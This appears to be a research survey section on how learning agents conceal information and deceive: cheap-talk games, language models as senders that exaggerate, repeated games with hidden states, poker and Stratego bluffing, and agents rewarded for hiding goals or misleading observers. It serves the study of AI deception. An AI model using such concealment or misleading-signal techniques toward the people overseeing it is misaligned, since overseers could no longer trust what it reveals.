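Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

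When b = 0.05, the expression comes to 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The cut points are 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver's actions are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A sender in state 0.4 prefers the action 0.45. The honest message leads to 0.3, which is 0.15 too low, and the next message up leads to 0.733, which is 0.283 too high, so the sender does better by telling the truth.

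Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist. An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the receiver's average loss. The sender's average loss is always higher than the receiver's by b², which is 0.0025 here.

| Outcome when b = 0.05 | Cut points | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | None | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
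| Three intervals | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Full disclosure (not an equilibrium) | – | The state itself | 0 | 0.0025 |

Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel prove this for a wider class of games, under further assumptions. The sender would do even better under full disclosure, but it can't commit to that, and it gains by exaggerating once it sees the state. In the three-interval equilibrium, the sender conceals information without misreporting any. It deceives nobody by Fallis and Lewis's definition, since each message only rules out false states.

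An equilibrium with two intervals exists only if 4b is below 1, so from b = 0.25 upward the only equilibrium is babbling. Just below that limit the sender can reveal very little, and at b = 0.2 the lower interval covers only the states below 0.1. At b = 0.25, no sender has a reason to admit to a low state, because even a sender in state 0 wants the action 0.25, which is halfway between 0 and the 0.5 that an uninformed receiver would choose.

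The general result has held up. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof. The theory doesn't settle which equilibrium agents will reach, or whether learning agents will reach one.

### What simple learners reveal

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two Q-learners play a simplified version of the game. The state took one of six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1) with equal probability. The sender had six messages, and the receiver had eleven actions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both agents chose using the softmax rule with a temperature that fell steadily towards zero, so they explored widely at first and hardly at all by the end. Their rewards depended only on the state and the receiver's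 action, so any concealment would be learned from those rewards.

Condorelli and Furlan ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 biases, spaced evenly from 0 to 0.5. They stopped a run once the relative change in both agents' policies had stayed below 0.1% for 10,000 rounds in a row. Every run met this criterion within the limit of ten million rounds, usually in under a million. Most runs ended in an equilibrium. The exceptions clustered around the bias where full disclosure stops being an equilibrium and the bias where babbling becomes the only equilibrium, and even there the agents had little to gain by changing their strategies.

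Honesty is easier to sustain here than in the continuous game because the states are 0.2 apart. A sender with a bias below 0.1 would get an action further from its ideal by claiming the next state up than by telling the truth, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. The table shows the result of applying the indifference condition to the six states. The last column gives the mutual information between state and message as a share of its maximum.

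| Bias | States that share a message in the most informative equilibrium | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 25% |
| Above 0.3 | All | 0% |

The learners followed this pattern fairly closely, revealing less as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and tended to reach the second when the sender was almost indifferent between the two. The result held with three or nine states, with different loss functions and with spare messages.

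The learners disclosed everything only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already dropped to an equilibrium that conveys only 56% of the information, the best one available when the bias is just above 0.1. Full disclosure was still an equilibrium at 0.05 and would have been better for both agents. A small conflict of interest can therefore reduce the information learners share by far more than is necessary in theory.

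When Condorelli and Furlan lowered the temperature more slowly, so that the agents explored for longer, the outcomes moved closer to the best equilibrium.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* describes how exploration can also make a sender less honest. Its sender is a Q-learner with 21 states, and its receiver knows the sender's current policy and always responds optimally to it. Because the sender sometimes picks messages at random, the receiver discounts every message a little and shifts its action towards 0.5. A sender in state 0.2 then gets an action that is too high, which it can correct by using the message for a lower state. Neighbouring states near the ends of the range come to share messages. In 1,000 simulations with no bias, the sender never settled on full disclosure, even when it started there, but the agents still obtained at least 98% of the possible benefit. The same effect might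 contribute to the larger shortfall in Condorelli and Furlan's experiment, but they did not test for it.

The two studies disagree about where learning leads when the sender is biased. *The Algorithmic Advantage* proves that its sender can't settle on any equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the gap between states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used stable, vague messages for high states and kept changing its messages for low ones. In each low state, it learned to use the message of a higher state. This eventually left the lowest message almost unused, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and answered with a value close to 0.5. The sender then began using that message in middling states, and the cycle continued.

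This unstable language conveyed more than Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium, and both players earned more. Their limit therefore applies to settled strategies, and agents that are still adapting can reveal more. The studies' results probably differ because Condorelli and Furlan's agents stop exploring, which freezes their strategies, while the sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* never stops and faces a receiver that keeps up with every change. The paper conjectures that a slower receiver would get less informative messages. It also reports that with a bias, longer exploration eventually makes the sender worse off, unlike in Condorelli and Furlan's experiment.

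When Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less on average than it would under babbling, and the sender earned more. They say they have no convincing explanation, but suggest that the receiver may have had several equally good actions to choose from. This can't fully explain the result, because choosing among equally good actions doesn't lower the receiver's payoff. If the comparison is sound, the receivers had failed to learn their best response, which would have earned them at least the babbling payoff, and the senders benefited from that failure. The effect appeared with only one distribution of states, so it is weak evidence that senders generally learn to exploit receivers.

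### Neural networks with targets on a circle

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, studied the same question with small neural networks. They put the state on a circle so that the game could vary continuously from full cooperation to full conflict. The sender sees its target, a random angle. The receiver's target is b degrees further round, but the receiver sees only the sender's message, which is one symbol from a vocabulary of 64 to 256. The receiver then picks an angle, and each agent's loss is the distance in degrees between that angle and its own target.

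The agents share a target at b = 0° and have opposite targets at b = 180°. When the targets are opposite, the two losses always add up to 180°, so one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's. If the messages carry no information, the receiver can only guess, and each agent loses 90° on average. A combined average loss below 180° therefore shows that the messages carried some information.

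Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven biases spaced 30° apart. For each bias, they tried 100 combinations of training settings and averaged each combination over five runs. The lowest combined loss they reached rose steadily with the bias. At 120°, information transfer was erratic and negligible, and at 180° the messages were uninformative after some early instability. They report the best settings for each bias, so the results show what such networks can learn rather than what they usually learn.

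Noukhovitch and colleagues take this pattern as support for Crawford and Sobel's theory, but they did not calculate the equilibria of their own game, which is played on a circle. The interval argument does not work there. It requires each interval on a line to be 4b longer than its neighbour on one side. Arcs on a circle would have to keep growing all the way round, but the last arc borders the first, so this is impossible for any bias above zero. The circular game therefore seems to have no informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's kind, and the networks probably communicate only because both keep adapting. This fits their report that training generally never settled on one policy. They also note that partial communication can persist in this way even in a zero-sum game.

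### When the receiver reads the sender

Noukhovitch and colleagues then replaced the symbols with continuous messages. The sender chose the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the message was a number drawn from it. The combined losses fell, but the sender did not always benefit. In the best runs at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver's loss was close to zero and the sender's was close to the full bias, which is more than the 90° it would have lost by conveying nothing.

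Noukhovitch and colleagues describe this as manipulation by the receiver, following biologists who reserve "communication" for exchanges that benefit both sides. In this report's terms, the sender failed to conceal information it had reason to hide.

The sender could have hidden its target by sending pure noise. In an appendix, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. The manipulation largely disappeared, and the agents shared the losses much more evenly, even at 120°. The original result was therefore probably due to a training problem, not a general property of continuous messages. The training methods may also have favoured the receiver, which could calculate exactly how to reduce its loss, while the sender had to estimate this by trial and error with REINFORCE. What an agent reveals can thus depend on both how well it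 learns to hide information and how much it gains by hiding it.

The example also shows that the combined loss is a flawed measure of communication, because it can be the same for a lopsided outcome and an even one. With a bias of 120°, an action on the receiver's target gives the receiver a loss of 0° and the sender a loss of 120°, while an action midway between the targets gives each a loss of 60°. Both outcomes add up to 120°. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest adding the squares of the losses instead, which gives 14,400 for the lopsided outcome and 7,200 for the even one. They present this as a rough guide for choosing training settings, and advise checking separately that both agents do better with the channel than without it. An agent that already does well without communication may have no reason to use the channel, as they found in a separate negotiation game.

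### People tend to say more than the theory predicts

Experiments with people usually find that senders reveal less as the conflict of interest grows, but still more than they would in equilibrium. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports a laboratory study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver chose a number from 1 to 9 and wanted it to match the state, while the sender wanted it to be higher than the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two participants were paired more than once. The table compares the correlations predicted by the most informative equilibrium with those observed.

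| Sender's bias | State and message (predicted / observed) | Message and action (predicted / observed) | State and action (predicted / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

At every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than the theory allows and receivers relied more on their messages. Yet at the moderate biases of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' actions followed the state slightly less closely than predicted. This explains why Condorelli and Furlan cite the experiment as evidence that people communicate slightly too little, while most other authors cite it as evidence that they communicate too much.

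Cai and Wang attribute the loss to mismatched levels of sophistication. Some senders tell the truth, while others send the number they want the receiver to choose. Some receivers believe what they hear, while others subtract the bias. A suspicious receiver who meets an honest sender corrects for an exaggeration that isn't there. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to one of these types.

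When the conflict of interest was large, receivers lost points by trusting senders. With a bias of 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, but they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9, above the predicted 29.5. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in sessions of up to 31 rounds, so the receivers' losses continued.

The excess honesty might have arisen because people had to send numbers, which forced them to be precise. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this with 74 people in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action 40 or 80 higher than the state, equivalent to biases of 0.2 and 0.4 on Crawford and Sobel's scale. Some senders picked a number on a slider, and others typed whatever they liked.

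Letting senders write free text did not bring people closer to equilibrium. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text messages and 0.47 with numerical ones. At the larger bias, where babbling is the only equilibrium, senders earned $1.16 more per round with text, while receivers' gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The complexity of the game may matter more than the form of the message. *Cheap Talk Games*, an experiment with Taiwanese subjects, also found more communication than equilibrium predicts, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium with three states than with five.

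### Language models exaggerate without concealing

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the continuous game. They gave each model the true state, the bias and both players' payoffs, and asked it for one short message. In some prompts they also told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in others they stressed honesty. The receiver was a statistical program that was trained on some of a model's messages and then estimated the state from others.

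The table shows the average share of the information about the state that the messages carried, next to the largest share that Crawford and Sobel's equilibria allow. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Maximum number of intervals | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
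| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models usually reported the state plus the bias. With a bias of 0.12, a model in state 0.4 would report 0.52. The report is false if taken literally, but a receiver that knows the habit can subtract 0.12 and recover the state. Telling a model to maximise its payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. The strategy is a best response to a receiver that believes every number, since that receiver would choose 0.52, the action the model wants. It also matches the behaviour of the human senders who named the action they wanted.

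In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the equilibrium rather than derived it, since the formula is well known and probably appears in their training data. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly named the correct ones instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

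The first analysis of this test was badly wrong because some messages gave an interval's number and others gave its endpoints, and the decoding program put both on a single scale. As a result, GPT-5.5 appeared to use only two intervals at a bias of 0.01, although 80% of its messages correctly named one of seven intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by reading the intervals directly from the text of the messages.

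The models had no incentive to be vague in this experiment. The receiver had already learned to correct for each model's exaggeration, so a model that revealed everything lost b², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12. It would have lost 0.0496 by reporting in equilibrium intervals. The models also received no reward for their messages and did not learn from one round to the next. Their openness is therefore weak evidence of what a language model would learn to conceal if training rewarded it for the receiver's choices.

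## Hiding information and bluffing through actions

Agents can give away what they know without sending any messages. A trader who knows a share is undervalued can profit only by buying it, but other traders may notice the purchases and raise their prices. An agent in this position has to weigh using its information now against keeping it for later. Shoppers face a similar choice if a seller bases prices on their past purchases, and may pretend to be less interested than they are.

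Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this trade-off in the 1960s. They presented it in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). Their starting point was that each side in arms talks was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons technology. The reports later appeared as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995).

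### When it pays to ignore private information

In Aumann and Maschler's model, two players play the same game for many rounds. Chance picks state A or state B at the start, and the state never changes. The informed player knows the state, while the uninformed player knows only how likely each one is. In every round, the informed player chooses top or bottom and the uninformed player chooses left or right at the same time. Whatever the informed player earns, the other loses, and both care about their average payoff across all rounds.

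Both players see each other's actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) point out in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* that an uninformed player who saw the payoffs could quickly work out the state. The table gives the informed player's payoffs in a game where hiding is the best policy.

| Informed player's action | State A, left | State A, right | State B, left | State B, right |
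|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely. An informed player that uses what it knows plays top in state A and bottom in state B. It earns 1/2 on average in the first round, because its opponent has to guess. But its first action reveals the state, so from then on the opponent plays right in state A and left in state B, and the informed player earns nothing more.

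Suppose the informed player ignores the state and tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between top and bottom. Its opponent then learns nothing about the state. An opponent who plays left loses 1 only if the state is A and the coin picks top, and one who plays right loses 1 only if the state is B and the coin picks bottom. Each case has a probability of 1/4, so the informed player earns 1/4 per round on average whatever the opponent does. Over 100 rounds this comes to 25 points, compared with half a point from using the information immediately.

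If the number of rounds is fixed, the informed player can do slightly better by tossing the coin in every round but the last, then using what it knows. In 100 rounds this adds a quarter of a point. More complex strategies can add more, but the total gain above the long-run rate grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero.

Sometimes the informed player does better by revealing the state. If both 1s in the table become −1, an informed player that ignores the state loses 1/4 per round. It can avoid any loss by playing bottom in state A and top in state B. This reveals the state at once, but the opponent cannot exploit it.

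### When it pays to reveal part of it

Aumann and Maschler also gave an example between these extremes, which Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019) reproduce in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*. In this example, state A can only help the informed player and state B can only hurt that player.

| Informed player's action | State A, left | State A, right | State B, left | State B, right |
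|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

When the two states are equally likely, an informed player that ignores the state can't average more than 0, because its opponent can always play left. If it reveals the state, it can earn 2/3 per round in state A by playing top two thirds of the time, but it loses 2/3 per round in state B, so it also averages 0.

The informed player does better by hiding state A half the time. In state B it always plays bottom. In state A it tosses a coin once, at the start, to decide whether to play bottom in every round or play openly and earn 2/3 per round. An opponent that sees only bottom gives state A a probability of (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. If the opponent plays right, it loses 2 with probability 1/3 and wins 1 with probability 2/3, which averages 0, the same as playing left. The informed player therefore breaks even on average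 when it plays only bottom. It plays openly in the remaining quarter of games, so its overall average is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 per round.

In state A, the informed player earns no more by playing openly than by hiding the state, as long as the opponent responds to a run of bottom moves by playing right one third of the time. The informed player therefore has no reason to abandon the mixture after learning the state. The sender in the Bayesian persuasion example, by contrast, had to commit in advance.

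A single rule covers all these games. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player gives to state A, and let u(p) be the most that the informed player can earn per round without using its information. By acting differently in the two states, the informed player can split p into several possible beliefs. Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia article that shares the title *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves that it can produce any set of beliefs whose average is p. If belief p₁ arises with probability λ₁, belief p₂ with probability λ₂ and so on, the best long-run average is

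cav u(p) = max Σ λᵢ u(pᵢ), subject to Σ λᵢ pᵢ = p

The curve cav u is the concave envelope of u, the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. It touches the peaks and passes straight over the dips.

In the hiding game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already an arch, so the string lies on it everywhere and splitting the belief can't raise the payoff. For instance, splitting a belief of 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4 would lower the payoff from 0.25 to 0.1875. With the signs reversed, u(p) = −p(1 − p) sags in the middle, so the string runs straight from p = 0 to p = 1, which means full revelation. In the partial-revelation game, u rises from −2/3 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/3, stays flat until p = 2/3, then rises to 2/3 at p = 1. The string runs straight from the point at 1/3 to the point at 1, passing over p = 1/2 at a height of 1/6.

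| Game, at even odds | Information ignored | Information revealed | Best long-run average | Opponent's belief in A under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Hiding game with signs reversed | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Aumann and Maschler's partial revelation | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 or 1 |
| Zamir's partial revelation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 or 3/4 |

Gilpin and Sandholm credit the game in the last row to Shmuel Zamir. The informed player chooses between two rows, top and bottom, and the uninformed player has three actions. In state A, top gives the informed player 4, 0 and 2 against those actions, and bottom gives 4, 0 and −2. In state B, top gives 0, 4 and −2, and bottom gives 0, 4 and 2. The informed player picks one row at the start and plays it in every round, choosing top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. When the uninformed player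 sees top, it believes the state is A with probability 3/4 and expects to lose 3, 1 and 1 from its three actions. The informed player therefore earns 1 per round, whereas it would earn nothing by hiding the state completely or revealing it fully.

The informed player can't earn more than the envelope because an opponent's belief can't keep moving forever. Renault shows that, at even odds, the belief moves by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds, which is half a percentage point per round when T is 10,000. Once the belief has nearly settled, the informed player must be acting in almost the same way in both states, so it earns about u(p) at that belief.

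*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the formula to other long-run payoffs, such as winning if some action occurs infinitely often. For these payoffs, the formula gives the most that the informed player can guarantee. If the state changes from time to time, information revealed earlier goes out of date. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the informed player's best strategy then typically alternates between phases of hiding and revealing information.

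The uninformed player has to know the informed player's strategy to calculate its beliefs. A learning agent would have to estimate that strategy from experience, so an informed opponent could probably profit from its information for longer than the theory allows.

### Bluffing in a one-card betting game

In poker, every hand brings new private information, and a bet can reveal it. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a simple model of the last round of betting in *The Endgame in Poker*. Two players have each put 1 into the pot. One of them, the bettor, draws a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the bettor sees it. A strong card beats the opponent's hand, and a weak card loses to it. The bettor can bet 1 more or check, and after a check the stronger hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1, and the stronger hand then takes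 everything.

The bettor always bets with a strong card, since betting can't leave it worse off. If it never bet with a weak card, a bet would prove its card was strong and the opponent would always fold, but if it always did, the opponent would always call. At equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with one third of its weak cards and the opponent calls two thirds of the time.

Suppose the opponent faces a bet. Strong cards account for 1/2 of all deals and bluffs for 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the probability that the card is strong is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. Calling wins 3 (the pot plus the bet) with probability 1/4 and loses 1 with probability 3/4. The expected gain and loss are both 3/4, so calling is worth the same as folding, and the opponent can't do better by choosing either more often.

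A bettor with a weak card gains nothing by checking. If it bluffs, it wins the pot of 2 when the opponent folds, which happens one third of the time, and loses its bet of 1 the other two thirds. Bluffing also averages 0, so the bettor can't gain by changing how often it bluffs. Bluffing helps the bettor indirectly, because it persuades the opponent to call when the bettor's card is strong.

| Share of weak cards the bettor bluffs with | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average profit per deal |
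|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | 0 |
| One third | Folding and calling are equally good | 1/3 |
| One half | Always call | 1/4 |
| All | Always call | 0 |

A bettor that is honest about its weak cards therefore gains nothing from its private information. Every bluff raises the opponent's belief that the card is strong from 1/2 to 3/4, so bluffing is deceptive by both Skyrms's definition and Fallis and Lewis's. Bluffs still deceive at equilibrium because most bets are honest.

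For an ante of a, a bet of b and a probability P of a strong card, Ferguson and Ferguson give the general formulas

bluffing rate = [b/(2a + b)] × [P/(1 − P)], and folding rate = b/(2a + b)

These hold as long as P is below (2a + b)/(2a + 2b). When P is higher, the bettor should always bet and the opponent should always fold.

The size of a bet can also reveal information. Ferguson and Ferguson warn against choosing the bet size according to the card, and they report an earlier result that the bettor should always bet the maximum. In the example above, the bettor's average profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if it can bet 2, and to 2/3 if it can bet 4.

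With more rounds of betting, the bettor should bluff with fewer weak cards each round. Suppose the card is strong one third of the time and there are two rounds, in each of which the bettor can bet as much as is already in the pot. The bettor should open with 5/8 of its weak cards and, if the opponent calls, bet again with only 2/5 of those. The probability that its card is strong rises from 1/3 to 4/9 after the opening bet and to 2/3 after the second. A bettor that never continued a bluff into the second round would be easy to detect, but one that always did would bluff too often.

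### Self-play in poker and Stratego

A simple learner could have trouble finding these mixtures. If its opponent folds too often, it learns to bluff more. The opponent then learns to call more, so the learner bluffs less, and the cycle starts again. Researchers have nevertheless used only the game's rewards to train programs that play such games better than any human.

In 2017, Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat champion players at two-player poker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, notes that Libratus made aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot) that top players did not use at the time. The one-card game suggests why overbets can work, since a larger bet is more profitable for a player whose opponent can't tell its bluffs from its strong hands.

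Learning agents took longer to master Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, than poker. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, compared with only 1,326 possible private hands in two-player Texas hold'em. A large industrial project published its results in 2022, but the best human players were still stronger than its agent. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, and its training cost only a few thousand dollars.

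Ataraxos started with no knowledge of strategy and learned by playing against itself, with training making the decisions that led to wins more likely. To keep its strategy from cycling, Sokota and colleagues combined large updates with strong regularisation (a pull away from extreme strategies) early in training, then reduced both over time. A separate network learned to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, the program used those estimates to sample possible positions, tried out its options in each, and adjusted its choice based on the results.

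The match was a good test of whether the program had learned to hide its intentions. Sokota and colleagues say that strong play in Stratego requires substantial randomisation. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had 20 games over three weeks to look for habits he could exploit. Ataraxos also won all four of its series against top players of Barrage Stratego, a faster version that demands more bluffing and sandbagging (making a strong position look weak).

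Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent's reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. None of this training rewarded deception directly, so any bluffing or concealment these programs use comes from the games' own payoffs. The wins alone don't show how much deception contributed.

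### Rewarding an agent for hiding its goal

Researchers can also pay an agent for secrecy directly. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. An agent called Alice knows which of several goals earns a reward, and another called Bob has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, without Bob or any model of him, to maximise

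E[reward] + β I(A; G | S)

Here I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action A and the goal G for someone who can see her position S. A positive β rewards her for revealing her goal, and a negative β penalises her for it. If she goes left with probability 0.9 when the goal is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right, her action carries 0.53 bits about the goal. If she goes up in both cases, it carries none.

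Strouse and colleagues estimate this quantity by comparing her policy for the current goal with her average policy over all goals. A variant for observers who can't see her actions instead penalises the information her positions reveal about the goal, but she must count how often she visits each position.

Strouse and colleagues' first test used a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners. Reaching the correct one earned 1 point, and reaching the other lost 1. With a negative β, Alice moved straight up until she had to turn towards her goal. With a positive β, she signalled the goal with her first step. The researchers then froze her policy and trained Bob to race her. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it than when she signalled it.

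Secrecy did not lengthen Alice's path in that game, because she could choose between equally short routes. In a second game, each agent needed a key to open one of two doors. Alice could take a nearby key that fitted only her door, or a master key on a longer route that revealed nothing. Without a penalty for giving away information, she always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied her almost every time. In about half of the training runs with the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key instead, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time.

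Alice never met an opponent while she was learning, so her secrecy in these experiments comes from the added term, not from competition. The experiments show that an agent can learn useful concealment without understanding its observer, but not that it would discover concealment by itself. A penalty on mutual information also gives no incentive to misreport, since a consistently false signal carries as much information as a true one.

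### Rescue the General

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) directly rewarded agents for misleading others. Their game, Rescue the General, is modelled on party games such as Werewolf, but players can't send messages and can only move and shoot. In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him, and one green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. Each soldier sees only a few tiles around it. Only red can see which team the others belong to, so the blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

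Red earns 10 points if the general dies, loses 10 if blue rescues him, and gets 5 if time runs out. In half of the training runs, Aitchison and colleagues added a bonus for actions that would mislead other players about red's role. Red estimates how an observer would interpret an action a by calculating

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z)

where π_z(a) is the probability that a player in role z would take the action, P(z) is the observer's current belief that red has role z, and the sum covers all three roles. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief that the player is red is multiplied by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes red look less like itself.

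Suppose a blue soldier thinks an unknown player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The player is in fact red, and walks towards some trees. Red, green and blue players would do this with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, so ρ = 0.1/0.22 = 0.45. The soldier's belief that the player is red falls to 0.09, and red gets a bonus of 0.79 (using natural logarithms). If red fires a shot instead, which red, green and blue players would do with probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.05, ρ is 3.8. The soldier's belief that the player is red rises to 0.76, and red loses 1.33.

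The calculation uses red's estimate of what the observer knows. Shooting at the general gives red away only if the observer knows the general is there. Red learned to make these estimates by training on the other agents' actual predictions, which an ordinary player could never see.

Red was trained with the bonus in four runs and without it in four others. At the end of training, blue players gave the true role of each player an average probability of 0.617 against red opponents trained with the bonus, compared with 0.707 against those trained without it. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player would have scored 0.659 by relying only on the number of players in each team, so they conclude that deception made blue's observations worse than useless. But the margins of error on the two averages are 0.08 and 0.07, too wide to be confident in that conclusion.

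Red's average score improved from −8.71 to −7.21, but only at the end of training, and red still lost most games. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Either deception helped little in this game or it was too hard to discover by trial and error.

The green player learned to disguise its role, though it never received a bonus for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to look like something else to avoid being shot by blue. If so, green learned to deceive from its ordinary reward, but in response to a red player that the experimenters had rewarded for deception.

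### Deceptive movement

An agent that travels to a secret destination reveals it by the route it takes. John Tsitsiklis and Kuang Xu, whose work Strouse and colleagues discuss, showed that the longer such an agent delays its arrival, the harder it can make its goal for an adversary to predict. Researchers in deceptive path planning look for routes that use this delay effectively to hide the destination.

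Many planners assume an observer that expects efficient movement. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind. For each possible goal, the observer compares the lowest-cost route from the start with the lowest-cost route that begins with the path seen so far. Each unit of extra cost in the second route divides the odds of that goal by e, or about 2.7. If goals A and B were equally likely at first, and the path so far adds one unit to the cost of reaching A and nothing to the cost of reaching B, the observer gives A a probability of 27%.

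An agent that wants to hide its goal from an observer can head for a decoy, which resembles misreporting, or keep several goals equally plausible, which is a form of concealment. If the observer can see only part of the area, the agent can also stay out of sight. Yammanuru and colleagues found that an agent can sometimes mislead the observer more effectively by deliberately staying in view than by hiding. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes a planner that handles several agents at once and recalculates their routes as they move.

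These planners deceive because their designers made deception the objective. They also rely on an observer that never learns to expect deception, like a receiver that has stopped updating. In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) let both sides learn in a game where a robber tries to reach a target before a police officer works out which target it is. They shaped the robber's rewards to encourage deception, so although they describe the strategies as emerging from training, the result doesn't show that the robber would have learned to deceive from the game alone.

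*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by calculating an equilibrium. An attacker has a secret goal, and a defender watches it move and decides where to send resources. At equilibrium, the attacker chooses at random between the shortest path and longer ones, because a defender that knew it always took detours could infer the goal anyway. This bluffing through movement follows from the payoffs alone.

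### Signalling to a partner while an opponent watches

Hiding information is harder when an ally and an opponent see the same actions. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, two players called peasants work together against a third, the landlord, but they can communicate only through the cards they play, which the landlord also sees. Sokota and colleagues used the methods behind Ataraxos to train an agent for this game, and it beat the two leading programs. Self-play can therefore work in this kind of game, but this result does not show how much of the peasants' success came from signals that the landlord failed to understand.

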